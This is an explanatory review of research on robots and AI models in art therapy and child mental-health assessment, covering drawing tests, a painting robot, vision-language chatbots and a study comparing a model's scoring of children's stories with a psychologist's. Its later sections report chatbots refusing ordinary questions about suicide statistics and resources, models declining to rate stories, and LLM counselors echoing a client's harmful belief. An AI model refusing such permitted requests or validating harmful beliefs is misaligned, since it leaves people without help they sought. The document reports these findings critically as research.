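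The evidence linking dark drawings to mental disorders is fairly good at the level of groups. In *Tree Imagery in Drawing Tests for Screening Mental Disorders*, Guo, Feng and colleagues (2026) pooled 42 studies in which 8,552 people with and without mental disorders drew trees. Of the 45 features that appeared in at least three studies, 24 had a statistically significant association with mental disorders. The odds of having a disorder were about twice as high among people who blackened the tree as among those who did not (odds ratio 2.01, 95% confidence interval 1.29 to 3.09). For affective disorders, such as depression and anxiety, the odds ratio was 1.71.

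An earlier review by the same group, *Analysis of the screening and predicting characteristics of the house-tree-person drawing test* (Guo, Feng and colleagues, 2023), covered 30 studies and 6,295 people. It reports an odds ratio of 2.72 for shaded or blackened drawings, based on four studies. Most of the 30 studies also appear in the later review, so the two results are not independent evidence.

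An odds ratio of 2 is of little use for judging one person. Suppose 100 of 1,000 teenagers have a depressive disorder, and 20% of the other 900 blacken their trees. With an odds ratio of 2, about 33 of the 100 depressed teenagers would do the same. A robot that flagged every dark tree would raise 213 alarms, 180 of them false, and would miss 67 of the depressed teenagers. The 20% is invented, but other plausible values lead to the same conclusion.

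In the 2026 review, simplified drawing had the highest odds ratio, at 7.07 (3.63 to 13.75), and a very small tree had a ratio of 3.93. A robot that looked for black and red would be relying on one of the weaker indicators and might overlook a tiny, sparse sketch. But if it raised an alarm at every simplified drawing, about three out of four alarms would still be false under the assumptions above.

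Applying these results to art therapy would be a further extrapolation. The studies compared people at a single point in time, and none of the clinical groups in the 2026 review was selected for self-harm or suicide risk. The participants also drew what an examiner asked for, whereas the teenager at the clinic chose her own subject. Results for blackened trees varied widely between studies, so the average may not hold in a given clinic.

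Inconsistent scoring is another weakness. The 30 studies in the 2023 review used 341 different drawing features, only 50 of which appeared three times or more. Researchers also disagree about what some features mean. One interprets a chimney as a sign of family conflict, while others see warmth and openness to the outside world. A language model trained on this literature could produce either interpretation with equal confidence.

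Drawing tests have also done poorly at estimating intelligence, which is easier to check than emotion. In *Drawing a Close to the Use of Human Figure Drawings*, Imuta, Scarf and colleagues (2013) gave 100 young children and 100 adults a standard intelligence test and a test that estimates intelligence from a drawing of a person. Scores on the two tests were only weakly to modestly correlated. This shows that a test can stay popular for decades without measuring well what it is supposed to measure, though it doesn't prove that drawings reveal nothing about emotion.

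Supporters of projective tests no longer claim that a drawing is enough by itself. *Projective in Time*, a 2025 systematic review, acknowledges that these tests have become less popular in child and adolescent psychiatry and remain controversial. It defends them as a complement to interviews and questionnaires because they can bring out conflicts that patients do not report. *Children's drawings as a projective tool*, a 2023 study of mistreatment and sexual abuse, likewise treats drawings as partial tools within a full diagnostic process. Guo and colleagues recommend tree drawings only as an addition to other screening methods. A robot that diagnosed a patient from one painting would go beyond what even the defenders of these tests recommend.

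### The Halmstad painting robot

Cooney and Menezes wanted their robot to paint alongside a person. The prototype used Baxter, an adult-sized humanoid with two long arms and a face on a screen. It held a brush in one hand and a sponge in the other. This first version relied on brain waves and did not analyze the person's painting.

A later version analyzed the painting itself, as Cooney (2020) describes in the preprint *Robot art, in the eye of the beholder*. Software separated the camera image into hue, color intensity and brightness, picked out six basic hues and searched for lines. It then added up these features, weighting each hue by the area it covered, to estimate the picture's valence and arousal, the two dimensions the Cambridge coach used for faces. Light colors made the valence more positive and dark ones more negative, while diagonal lines affected arousal.

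The grey figure would probably score as negative because it is dark, and as aroused because of the warm red and any diagonal strokes. On a simple map of emotions, that combination is close to anger. The calculation does not include the fact that the red lines are on someone's arms. A red sunset over dark hills could produce almost the same two scores as blood on a grey body if the colors covered similar areas and the lines ran in similar directions. The robot could therefore label a painting of a holiday memory as angry, or find nothing unusual in a picture of an injury painted in pastel colors.

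Cooney and Menezes found that color can be an unreliable sign of emotion when colleagues looked at paintings by the first prototype. One blue background seemed excited instead of calm, probably because white paper showed through and increased the contrast. An orange and yellow one seemed relaxed, which they attributed to the long horizontal strokes that the robot used for convenience. One colleague found black positive, apparently out of personal taste. Two professional artists had helped work out the rules behind these paintings. Patients don't follow such rules, and their choice of colors may depend on which paints are available.

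People also disagree about what finished art expresses. In *Robot Art, in the Eye of the Beholder* (2021), Cooney notes that van Gogh's *Starry Night* might seem dreamy to one person and despairing to another. He proposes a personal profile of what a patient associates with each emotion. In a small survey, personalized art seemed to convey emotions more easily and clearly with recognizable objects than with abstract shapes. The survey covered how people understood the robot's art, so it does not show that a profile would help the robot understand theirs. The robot might learn from a profile that a teenager uses red for warmth, but the profile could become outdated just when her state changes.

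Cooney wanted the robot to answer a painting with a "visual metaphor", a different image with a similar emotional meaning. If someone painted a quiet forest, the robot might paint a brook. To find subjects, the prototype could search databases of pictures that people had rated for emotion. A search for anger returned injuries from one database and mutilation from another. If the robot classified the grey figure as angry and acted on such a search without supervision, it could respond to possible self-harm imagery by painting a wounded body. In the prototype, artists created the images and the motions for painting them, so the robot didn't paint search results on its own.

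### A partner that does not judge

Cooney and Menezes argue that a robot should take part in art therapy as a partner and never as a judge. Their practical argument is that early robots will make many mistakes, because art therapy requires a deep understanding of people. If a robot wrongly diagnoses a patient as unwell, a doctor might prescribe unnecessary medicine. If it reports that a patient in crisis is fine, caregivers may not help in time.

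They also object to the imbalance of power when a supposedly normal expert watches a supposedly abnormal patient and makes decisions about them. Some writers on human art therapy share this worry, particularly where therapist and patient hold different values. Better software would not resolve the objection, because it would apply even to a robot that made no mistakes.

The design still involves some judgment, though, because the robot would infer emotions from paintings, track them over time for a caregiver if the patient agreed, and alert someone in extreme cases. Cooney and Menezes considered a simpler robot that would only copy the patient's colors or ask how the patient felt. They rejected it on the reasonable grounds that people sometimes do not know how they feel, and that a robot that recognized the emotion could paint something more interesting than a copy.

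The position is most convincing as a limit on the robot's authority. The robot may need a guess about the grey figure to choose its next question, but it should not present that guess to the teenager as fact, and a clinician should decide what to do about it. It would also be dangerous for the robot to praise her brushwork and ignore every warning sign because judging was not its job.

Telling patients what their pictures mean can itself do harm. Cooney and Menezes, drawing on the art therapy literature, describe this as "contaminating" the personal meaning of the work. In therapy, the patient's own interpretation matters more than the therapist's, and the patient may not have worked it out yet. Cooney and Menezes therefore want the robot to ask patients what their pictures mean.

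Suppose the robot tells the teenager that her figure seems to be about hurting herself. If she was thinking of a friend, she may feel misunderstood and stop talking. If she had not decided what the figure was about, she may accept the robot's interpretation because it sounds sure. If she does, her answer when the therapist returns and asks about the painting will partly reflect that interpretation, and the therapist may not be able to tell which part. The robot's comment can therefore spoil an assessment as well as the therapy.

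The same can happen with a label for her mood. Cooney and Menezes point out that a person who was not angry may become angry when an algorithm labels them as angry, which makes the mistake look like a correct reading. A robot that avoids interpretations can still ask whether the teenager is safe, because that question concerns her life and does not require the robot to decide what the painting means.

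### Vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) converts images into numbers, processes them along with text, and answers in text. It can recognize much more in a painting than the Halmstad color calculation can. For example, it can report that a grey human figure has red lines on its arms, and it would usually tell a sunset from blood. But its description isn't enough to determine what matters most, which is whether the figure is part of a memory, a quotation or a cry for help. Researchers have mostly tried such models in art therapy through apps and websites, so the evidence about robots is indirect.

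*TherAIssist* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested an app for art therapy homework, not a robot. Over 30 days, 24 clients of five art therapists used it between therapy sessions. A client sketched a rough shape and chose what it should be, such as a tree or the sea, and an image generator filled in the details. A chatbot then asked about the picture. The clients completed 354 homework sessions, 266 of which included a discussion after the art-making.

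Two of the clients used the "sea" brush, one for a calm surface that expressed leisure and the other for rough waves that expressed suppressed anger. A therapist relied on the second client's words as well as the waves when she suggested that the client might be under considerable pressure. A program that recorded only "sea" would have treated the two pictures as the same.

One therapist noticed a large stone in a client's picture and would have asked what it represented, but feared that the chatbot might miss such a detail. A client complained that it might not notice whether a teacher in her picture was standing or sitting, which made its questions less specific. Another therapist worried that if the chatbot did understand the details, it might begin to interpret them and mislead clients about their own emotions. Better image recognition would help the chatbot notice details like the stone,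 but it could make misleading interpretations more likely by giving the chatbot more to interpret.

The image generator also complicated interpretation by adding details that clients had not intended. One client wanted to express guilt about time with a picture of clocks, but the generator produced flower baskets, and the client then suggested that the baskets might symbolize what time brings. Ten clients said that such unexpected details gave them new ideas, and one therapist welcomed the effect. But someone who interpreted the picture without knowing how it was made might attribute the baskets to the client's state of mind. If a robot adds paint to a patient's picture, it should record which marks it made.

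One way to address both of the therapists' worries is to have the model describe a picture in detail without interpreting it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring a Multimodal Chatbot as a Facilitator in Therapeutic Art Activity*, built a website on this principle, again without a robot. One module examines the user's drawing every three minutes, whenever the user saves it, and after any large change. It lists each element with its color, size and position, and the researchers instructed it not to speculate about meaning. A second module writes the chatbot's replies from this list, the drawing and the conversation.

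Five experts each tried the system for 15 to 20 minutes while playing a client. Only one was a certified art therapist; three were healing arts practitioners, and one was a graduate student in expressive arts therapy. They praised the chatbot's attention to visual details and its neutral tone, but the certified art therapist found the conversation too shallow for self-discovery. All five wanted a screening step to keep out people who might be destabilized by exploring their pictures without guidance.

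One exchange shows how hard it is to describe a painting without interpreting it. The student left a tiny purple dot on the canvas, probably by accident, and the chatbot remarked that she was "letting it stay in the dark". She liked the remark because it was nonjudgmental and treated even the smallest mark as valuable. But it attributed to her an intention she did not have. If the same system saw a drip of red paint on the grey figure's wrist, it might respond as though the teenager had meant to put it there.

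Even a factual remark can steer a patient, because it draws attention to some details and not others. If the robot says only that it sees red lines on the arms, the teenager will reasonably infer that it considers them the most important part of the picture. An open question about the whole painting would influence her less, though it might also let her avoid the subject. The experts also noted that the chatbot could not see the artist's face or movements. A robot's camera could record whether the drip was an accident or whether the teenager hesitated over the arms, but the robot would then have to interpret her behavior as well as her painting.

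In *Vision Language Models for Novel Art Therapy Evaluation in Schizophrenia*, Nenchev, Dannecker and colleagues (2025) used a model to track changes across 168 pictures by 14 patients, also without a robot. The model, CLIP, turned each picture into a list of numbers, so that pictures with similar content had similar lists. Over time, the patients' pictures became less like their first ones and differed more from one to the next. The researchers took this as a sign that art therapy expands creative expression, although new materials or a new theme could also make pictures more varied.

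This method could supply some of the context that Phillips considers essential. It might show that the grey figure is unlike anything the teenager has painted in six months, or that it is the twentieth of its kind. It could not show whether the change was for the better. Some of the 14 patients also produced far more varied pictures than others, so a change that is remarkable for one person may be routine for another.

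A single picture can give the wrong impression even when the patient is describing her current feelings. Kellerwessel, Kovács and Ujhelyi (2026), in *Not the happiest words came to my mind*, interviewed ten young adults who had spent 45 minutes making images of themselves with Midjourney, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions. The ten had the highest depression scores among 227 participants, and none was in psychiatric care. Some described switching suddenly from joyful pictures to harshly self-critical ones. A robot that saw only one of these pictures could have missed either their distress or what they found comforting.

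The interviews also support the idea that dark images can help, since participants found them a safe way to express difficult or extreme emotions. In an earlier analysis of all 227 people, those with higher depression scores used more negative language in their descriptions. That finding came from the words people typed, not from a model's interpretation of the pictures, which is another reason for a robot to ask what a picture is about before drawing conclusions from how it looks.

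In *A HeARTfelt Robot* (Pu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), 11 children aged 7 to 11 discussed pictures with Jibo, a small social robot whose replies came from the language model GPT-4. The children had not made the pictures, and the study was about learning to understand emotions, not therapy. For each picture, the robot asked the child to describe it or tell a story about it, and asked what emotion it made them feel, why, and when they had last felt that way.

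The researchers had designed one picture, of two teddy bears arguing in the street, to convey anger. Seven children said it made them feel angry or annoyed, but three found it funny or silly. A cheerful picture of a dancing elephant made one child afraid because it brought back a frightening memory about dancing. Software that assigned one emotion to each picture would have been wrong about some of these children's reactions, even if it had correctly identified everything in the pictures.

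Two of the three children who found the arguing bears funny later recalled real fights that had left them with negative feelings such as fear or confusion. One had fought with a brother. If the robot had stopped asking questions after hearing "silly", it would not have heard about these fights. The later questions let the children correct the first impression without the robot having to tell them what the picture meant.

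## A direct test against a psychologist: children's stories told to a robot

*Robot-Led Vision Language Model Wellbeing Assessment of Children* (Abbasi, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) compared a vision-language model's reading of children's stories with that of a clinically trained psychologist, whose reading served as the standard. At the University of Cambridge, 36 children had told a NAO robot stories about three pictures, and the psychologist and the model each scored the stories with the same manual. The model found 28% of the signs that the psychologist had marked, and about three-quarters of the signs it marked were false alarms.

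### Three pictures and a scoring manual

The pictures came from the Children's Apperception Test, a projective test published in 1949 in which a child makes up stories about animals. *Analysing Children’s Responses from Multiple Modalities During Robot-Assisted Assessment of Mental Wellbeing* (Abbasi, Spitale and colleagues, 2024) describes the original sessions with 41 children aged 8 to 13. The 2025 study used data from the 36 children whose guardians agreed to share it with a new team member.

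Each child sat alone with the robot for 30 to 45 minutes while a guardian and the researchers watched through a one-way mirror. A screen showed a tiger leaping at a monkey, a rabbit on a bed looking through an open door in a dark room, and a puppy lying on a bigger dog in a bathroom. NAO asked what was happening in each picture, what had happened before and what happened afterwards.

The manual lists signs to look for in a child's story, under headings such as fear and anxiety, regression, and repression and denial. One sign of repression and denial is that the child leaves figures or objects out of the story. For most of the manual, the model considered one sign at a time. It received the picture, the manual's instructions, a transcript of the child's answers and a description of the sign, and had to reply 1 if the story fitted the description and −1 if it did not. Two sections were multiple-choice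 instead. Each story required about 64 judgments.

NAO followed a script and did none of the scoring. Researchers transcribed the recordings by hand, so the transcripts didn't contain the speech recognition errors that a working robot would introduce. The model also had no access to the child's voice or face. The study therefore tested only one step of a session, interpreting an accurate transcript.

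The researchers ran the model four times, giving it the child's gender, age, both or neither. All four runs matched the psychologist about equally well, and the figures below come from the run that included gender.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each item in the table is one sign checked in one story. A hit is an item that both the model and the psychologist marked as present, a miss is one that only the psychologist marked, and a false alarm is one that only the model marked.

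| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct negatives | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 70 | 182 | 226 | 5,535 | 28% | 4% |
| Girls | 34 | 79 | 127 | 2,573 | 30% | 5% |
| Boys | 36 | 103 | 99 | 2,962 | 26% | 3% |

The psychologist marked only 252 of the 6,013 items as present, a base rate (the share of real cases among all cases examined) of 4.2%. Accuracy is misleading when the base rate is this low. The model's answers matched the psychologist's on 5,605 items (93%), but a program that ignored the stories and always answered "not present" would have matched on 5,761 (96%).

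Other measures are more informative. The model's sensitivity was 70 out of 252, or 28%. Its specificity, the share of harmless cases correctly not flagged, was 5,535 out of 5,761, or 96%. Its positive predictive value was 70 out of 296, or 24%. This value was low despite the high specificity because absent signs outnumbered present ones by 23 to 1, so even a 4% false-alarm rate produced three times as many false alarms as hits.

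On average, the psychologist marked seven items per child. The model found two of these, missed five and added six that the psychologist had not marked. A clinician who saw only the model's report would have seen about eight items per child, most of them not marked by the psychologist, and would not have known about the five it missed.

The model still did better than guessing. If it had scattered its 296 alarms at random, only about 12 would have matched the psychologist's marks, compared with the actual 70. Cohen's kappa is a standard way to measure agreement beyond chance:

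kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model and the psychologist agreed on 93.2% of items. Two raters who marked signs as rarely as they did would agree on 91.3% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.22. Perfect agreement would give 1, and the program that always answers "not present" would score 0. The researchers describe 0.22 as fair agreement. Kappa tends to be low when one answer is rare, so the sensitivity and positive predictive value are clearer evidence of the problem.

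The paper also reports a probability of agreement of only 13% for signs that were present. This is 70 out of 532, where the denominator appears to be every item that either the model or the psychologist scored as 1, so both misses and false alarms lower the figure. The table above contains only 478 such items, and the other 54 probably come from the multiple-choice sections. Quoting 13% as the share of signs that the model detected would understate its sensitivity by half.

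Repeating the assessment would have corrected few of these errors, because the model mostly made the same ones in the runs with and without the child's gender (kappa between the runs was 0.98). A clinic that reran the model to check a worrying result could easily mistake this consistency for confirmation. More instructions also made little difference. In a pilot, the researchers gave the model the original manual, a simplified version or no manual, and kappa ranged only from 0.18 to 0.22.

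### Girls and boys

The model raised false alarms on 4.7% of the items the psychologist had left unmarked for girls and 3.2% of those for boys. This difference was statistically significant (two-proportion z-test, p = 0.004), meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The difference in sensitivity between girls and boys could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46).

Mentioning the child's gender does not seem to have caused the gap, since girls also had more false alarms in the run that left it out (p = 0.021). The researchers suggest that girls may have told more expressive stories, which the model could have mistaken for signs of trouble. The psychologist marked slightly fewer items per girl (6.6) than per boy (7.3), while the model marked more (9.5 per girl and 7.1 per boy). A school that prioritized children by the model's totals would therefore have tended to see girls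 first, whereas the psychologist's totals slightly favored boys.

The p-value probably overstates the certainty of this result. The test treats 5,761 judgments as independent, but they came from 17 girls and 19 boys, and a few girls with unusually long or vivid stories could account for much of the gap. The psychologist may also have overlooked signs in the girls' stories that the model found. The study used only one psychologist, so it cannot rule this out.

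### How far the comparison goes

The paper scores the model on individual items and does not test whether it could pick out the children who were struggling, which is what a clinician needs to know. The model's 28% sensitivity therefore does not mean that a robot would overlook 72% of distressed children. A model could miss five of a child's seven signs and still correctly identify the child as needing attention from the other two, or it could find six and miss the one that mattered.

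The model's kappa of 0.22 would be easier to judge if a second psychologist had scored the same stories. If the two psychologists had reached a kappa of 0.8, the model's result would look very poor. If they had reached only 0.4, the test itself would be part of the problem.

Even a model that copied the psychologist perfectly might not have found the children with the most symptoms. In the larger group of 41, Abbasi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the psychologist's story scores between children with few, some and many symptoms on a mood questionnaire. Each symptom group had at most 16 children, so the study could have missed a real difference. The scores did vary with the picture. Among children with few or some symptoms, the rabbit in the dark room drew more marks than the other two pictures.

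The model was also weak by current standards. The researchers chose LLaVA 1.6, an open model from early 2024 with about seven billion parameters, because it could process the children's data locally. They limited each answer to 20 tokens (short pieces of text), too few for the model to reason about a story before judging it.

### Newer models and additional signals

Newer models have done well on a related task. In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) had models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 generation rate stories from the Thematic Apperception Test, on which the children's test is based. The models used eight seven-point scales for qualities such as self-esteem, the emotional tone of relationships and the handling of aggression. Their ratings of 90 stories from a published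 scoring guide were highly consistent with the averages of two to eight trained human raters.

A current model would therefore likely do better on the Cambridge stories, but it is unclear how much better. Rating the tone of a whole story is a different task from finding signs that occur in 4% of items. The guide's stories are meant to teach the scales, so they may be unusually clear, and the models may have seen the guide in their training data. The researchers also averaged the ratings of several models, selected because they agreed with one another, while a robot might have only one model.

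The guide originally contained 92 stories. Dzega and colleagues left out two with themes of physical intimacy and potential violence because some models declined to rate them, probably due to safety filters. A therapist would particularly want to hear about stories like these, but a robot whose software recorded such a refusal as "no concern" would fail to flag them.

Running current models on the Cambridge transcripts would be a better test, but outside researchers cannot easily do it because the participants did not consent to data sharing. The Cambridge team could run a newer open model on its own computers, as it did with LLaVA.

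Abbasi and colleagues also suggest adding facial expressions and speech. The earlier analysis of the same sessions gives some reason for caution. When children described a sad memory, those with the most symptoms showed more of the cheek and lip movements that make up a smile than the middle group did. The analysis compared many facial and vocal features in small groups, so this difference may not replicate. *Computational Audio Modelling for Robot-Assisted Assessment of Children’s Mental Wellbeing* examined the voices of 26 children in the picture task, and the team concluded that speech features were useful but might not be sufficient alone.

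### The same robot with a questionnaire

NAO did much better in another part of the same sessions, when it read two standard questionnaires aloud. The Short Mood and Feelings Questionnaire has 13 statements about the past two weeks, such as "You felt lonely", which the child rates as not true, sometimes or true. The other used 25 statements from the Revised Child Anxiety and Depression Scale, covering generalized anxiety, panic and low mood, with answers from "never" to "always". The children and their parents had each answered these 25 statements online before the session.

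*Can Robots Help in the Evaluation of Mental Wellbeing in Children?* (Abbasi, Spitale and colleagues, 2022) reported results from the first 28 children and concluded that the robot seemed the most suitable of the three methods for identifying problems. The University of Cambridge announced that robots could detect such problems better than reports from parents or the children themselves.

The 2024 analysis of all 41 children supports this conclusion in a limited sense. The researchers divided the children into three groups by their score on the mood questionnaire, then compared the anxiety and depression scores of the groups with the fewest and the most symptoms. These two groups differed significantly on all four scores (anxiety, panic, low mood and the total) when the children answered the robot, on two when the children answered online, and on none when the parents answered. The total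 scores correlated with the mood questionnaire at 0.67 for the robot, 0.51 for the children's online answers and 0.16 for the parents' answers.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Child Wellbeing Assessment via Online Interactions* (Abbasi, Laban and colleagues, 2024), 40 other children in several countries talked with NAO in three video calls. Among the 14 with the most mood symptoms, the median anxiety and depression score was 26 when the robot asked the questions in the first call, compared with 9 when the children filled in the form online beforehand and 8.5 when their parents did.

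In both studies, however, the comparison favored the robot because NAO had asked the mood questions that defined the groups, and had done so in the same session. A child who was gloomy that day, or who enjoyed giving a robot dramatic answers, would have scored high on both questionnaires. In the laboratory study, families had completed the online forms anywhere from less than two hours to more than three weeks earlier. In the online study, the median for the high-symptom group fell from 26 to 18.5 by the second call. The researchers suggest that the children may have felt better or that the fall may reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move toward the average when measured again.

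Neither study compared the answers with a clinician's diagnosis, and the online study excluded children with known psychological conditions. The laboratory study's high-symptom group included children with mood scores as low as 5, although the online study gives the questionnaire's threshold as 8. The children may have been more honest with the robot, but higher scores are not necessarily more accurate.

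An experiment that compared a robot with a human interviewer gives better evidence that children confide in robots. Abbasi and colleagues cite a study by Bethel and colleagues in which 60 children were significantly more likely to tell the robot than the person that fellow students got teased about their looks.

Abbasi, Ford and colleagues (2024), in *Robotising Psychometrics*, checked whether the questionnaires still worked when a robot gave them, using Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a questionnaire's items vary together and usually lies between 0 and 1. With the robot, alpha was 0.85 for the mood questionnaire and 0.92 for the anxiety and depression statements, compared with 0.90 when children completed those statements online. The robot therefore did not make the answers less consistent, though children who hide how they feel can also answer consistently.

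### Asking and interpreting

A robot needs almost no understanding to give a questionnaire. It reads out a statement, and the child picks an answer on the screen. The child does the hardest part by deciding whether "You feel worthless" is true never, sometimes, often or always. The questionnaire's developers have already given each answer a fixed value and worked out how to score it. The robot's advantage may be that children find it easier to be frank with a robot than with a person. Abbasi told the University of Cambridge that they may feel they won't get into trouble for sharing secrets with it.

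A story about a rabbit, like the teenager's grey figure, can have several explanations, and the listener has to choose among them. NAO's friendly appearance may encourage a child to tell the story, but it does not help the model choose. This is why the robot could collect useful questionnaire answers while the model missed most of the signs the psychologist found in the stories.

Abbasi and colleagues warn that changing the questionnaire's statements would compromise the test's validity. This suggests that adding a language model could make a robot worse at giving questionnaires, because a robot that rephrased the statements to suit each child might seem more considerate but produce scores that nobody could interpret. They want child mental health practitioners to review what the robot collects and make the decisions, which is close to Cooney and Menezes' view that a robot should be a partner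 and not a judge.

A robot that is good at asking questions but poor at interpreting the answers could leave a child's distress unnoticed. In the sad-memory task, some children described being bullied, fighting with their families or missing someone. Researchers read the transcripts afterwards, so a person learned what the children had said. In a school or home where only the model processed the answers, a child might wrongly believe that telling the robot meant telling an adult.

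Even a questionnaire with fixed answers can lose a warning sign. In the analysis by Abbasi and colleagues, NAO waited five or six seconds for each answer, then moved on. When an answer was missing or invalid, the researchers replaced it with the child's most frequent answer. If a child had mostly answered "never" and then fell silent at "You feel worthless", the data would show another "never".

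## What the robot says back

In a conversation, a robot has to respond to what the patient has just said or painted, whereas a robot reading out a questionnaire can go on to the next item after any answer. When the teenager looks up from her grey figure, the robot could share her mood, try to lift it, ask about the picture or call the therapist. Researchers have studied each option, but seldom with robots in therapy.

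### Matching or distracting

A robot can match a patient's negative emotion, for example by speaking quietly about a sad painting or by adding something sad of its own. It can also distract the patient with something pleasant. When Cooney and Menezes designed the Halmstad painting robot, they cited studies that supported both approaches, although those studies measured different things.

In an experiment by Goetz and colleagues, people liked a robot more when its mood suited the situation than when it was always cheerful. Tapus and colleagues found that people preferred a robot whose behavior matched their personality. A robot that matches patients' moods may also spare them the effort of looking happy, and suppressing emotions tends to be a poor way of managing them. But neither study took place in art therapy or established whether people felt better afterwards, and a patient may well like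 a robot that matches their low mood yet feel worse after the session.

Drake and Winner found that distraction improved mood more than venting negative feelings did, possibly because it kept people from dwelling on their problems. Their study involved no robot, and distracting yourself is different from having a companion change the subject. Mood at the end of a session is also an incomplete measure. If the teenager is in danger, painting a beach for twenty minutes might cheer her up without her therapist learning anything more about the danger.

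Cooney and Menezes expect that patients would find a constantly cheerful robot boring or insincere. A patient might feel obliged to supply the negative side of the conversation herself, or conclude that something is wrong with her because she isn't as happy as the robot.

They therefore propose combining the two. The robot could match the patient's emotion at some moments to gain trust and distract at others, or do both in one picture, such as a sad scene with a rainbow. They draw on a study of Twitter conversations in which sympathy and recommendations tended to improve other people's emotions, while worrying, teasing and complaining often made them worse. Sympathy and worry are both responses to bad news, so it seems to matter which negative emotion the robot shows. A frightened patient probably needs the robot to show sympathy rather than fear.

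The proposal is sensible, but it doesn't settle when the robot should match the patient's emotion and when it should distract her. Acknowledging the emotion first seems safer, because a patient who hears only a pleasant change of subject can't tell whether the robot ignored her or failed to understand her. But matching depends on reading the emotion correctly, and a robot that responds sadly to a picture of a comic-book hero will look foolish. A robot that distracts can say the same pleasant thing to everyone, so developers with weak emotion recognition may be tempted to choose distraction, which would hide the recognition errors.

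### Answering disturbing art

The art therapist Phillips gives four guidelines for responding to violent imagery, and Cooney and Menezes adopt them for their robot. The therapist should explore the meaning of the art with the patient. She should accept strong emotions, including negative ones, and sometimes encourage the patient to express them. She should praise creativity and skill even when the subject is grim. If the content is disturbing, she should suggest other ways of expressing the same feelings.

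The robot might ask who the grey figure is and say that painful subjects are welcome here. It might also remark on how cold the thin paint makes the figure look. If the teenager painted the same injury week after week, the robot could suggest that she try painting the feeling as weather. Cooney and Menezes regard the advice to accept negative emotions as matching, and the praise and alternatives as distraction, so the guidelines already combine the two.

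Phillips also found that answering a picture with another picture was often better than words for exploring the first picture's meaning. A robot that can paint could use this approach, provided someone has checked what it might paint in response to an injury.

If a patient shows a picture to test the therapist, the therapist's visible shock can end the therapy. According to Phillips, patients may "write off" a therapist who cannot stay open, and may then feel alone with the problem. Even a patient who keeps coming may show only harmless pictures from then on, so the therapist misses the material she most needs to see. Cooney and Menezes therefore want the robot to respond without shock, fear or disgust.

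A robot's words can convey shock even though it has no startled expression to suppress. *VITA* (Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes, 2023) describes a robotic well-being coach from the University of Cambridge that screened everything its users said for content such as self-harm. If it detected any, it was to call the user's answer "very inappropriate", announce that it was stopping the session and fetch a researcher.

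Fetching a person is reasonable, but the robot's wording is inappropriate because it implies that someone who may just have disclosed self-harm has misbehaved. The robot could fetch the same researcher after saying, "Thank you for telling me. I'd like to bring in someone who can help, and I'll stay here until they come."

### Common wrong replies

False cheer ignores the painful part of what a patient has said. Suppose the teenager explains that the grey figure is how she felt all last winter, and the robot answers that grey is a lovely color and asks what she will paint next. Phillips recommends combining praise with questions about what the picture means. The robot offers only the praise, and the teenager learns that talking about the winter is unwelcome.

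A robot that interrupts a patient can sound falsely cheerful. For example, a man might get as far as "I've been sleeping better, but" before the robot congratulates him, and he then has to contradict it to finish his sentence. Some users of the VITA coach complained of interruptions, but the software meant to detect them found none in four weeks. When Spitale and colleagues checked five randomly chosen video clips, they found that users had been interrupted or kept waiting. They estimated an average of about three such problems per session, each lasting around three seconds. An error-free log is therefore weak evidence that a robot let its patients finish speaking.

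Robots can also impose an interpretation on what someone tells them. Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes (2024), in *Appropriateness of LLM-equipped Robotic Well-being Coach Language in the Workplace*, describe an exchange with the same coach, which they altered for privacy. An employee was grateful for a text from a friend with depression, who had woken up energized and left home after months on the couch. The robot said it was glad, but added that "something in her mind should change and you may feel very powerless". The employee had said nothing about feeling powerless. All the employees who later discussed this reply found it very inappropriate.

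A robot can impose advice in the same way. Cooney and Menezes suggest that a robot could invite people who express negative feelings to consider forgiveness, because researchers have linked forgiveness to well-being. A patient who has just painted the person who abused her might take the invitation as a reproach. Only someone who knows her history could judge whether it would help.

The clearest examples of the remaining errors come from text chatbots. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, spent 18 months with seven peer counselors who wrote prompts telling language models to use cognitive behavioral therapy. The counselors tested the prompts in 110 sessions, playing the client themselves. Three licensed psychologists also evaluated 27 simulated sessions, in which a model replied to what real clients had written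 to human counselors. The researchers derived 15 kinds of ethical violation from this material. They did not measure how often each occurs, and the models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3, are now old.

In one simulated session, a client who had talked about being rejected wrote that days like this were lonely and too depressing. The model apologized, replied that it was "unable to provide the help that you need", and recommended talking to a professional or a trusted person. One psychologist called this a further rejection. The same psychologist wanted the model to give a crisis line number, along with compassion and an explanation of its own limits, so a helpline number can be part of a good reply but does harm when it replaces one.

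Refusals also affect people who may not be in danger. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a 2026 primer, summarizes a 2025 RAND Corporation comparison of three chatbots. It reports that Gemini gave no direct answer when asked how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and that ChatGPT declined to name the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. A parent worried about a child might ask either question.

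Agreeing with a harmful belief can sound kind. Another client told the model she felt that her father wished she had never been born and that she was a burden. The model repeated the idea and called it "quite a heavy burden" for her to bear. According to Iftikhar and colleagues, all three psychologists thought the model had reinforced the belief when it should have questioned it.

The model matched the client's emotion, as a sympathetic listener would, but it also accepted her account of her father. A robot can respond to the pain without endorsing the belief, for example by saying that this must feel terrible and asking what happened to make her think so. The question is also fairer to her, since neither the robot nor the psychologists could know what her father thought.

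### What people thought of robot coaches

The Cambridge coaching studies show how people received such replies from an actual robot, though mainly in conversations about pleasant topics. In Axelsson and colleagues' study, Pepper asked each of the 20 participants about the past, the present and the future. For each, participants described two events that had affected them, two things they were grateful for and two accomplishments. The conversations lasted 31 minutes on average.

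A psychologist helped write Pepper's script, and phrases that seemed invalidating or patronizing were removed before anyone heard them. The psychologist then talked to the robot for an hour and noted further changes. Nobody can check a language model's replies this way, because the model generates them only after the patient has spoken. Participants enjoyed the exercises and accepted Pepper as a possible coach. On most measures they preferred the version that adapted to their expressions, but they still thought the robot's skills needed improvement.

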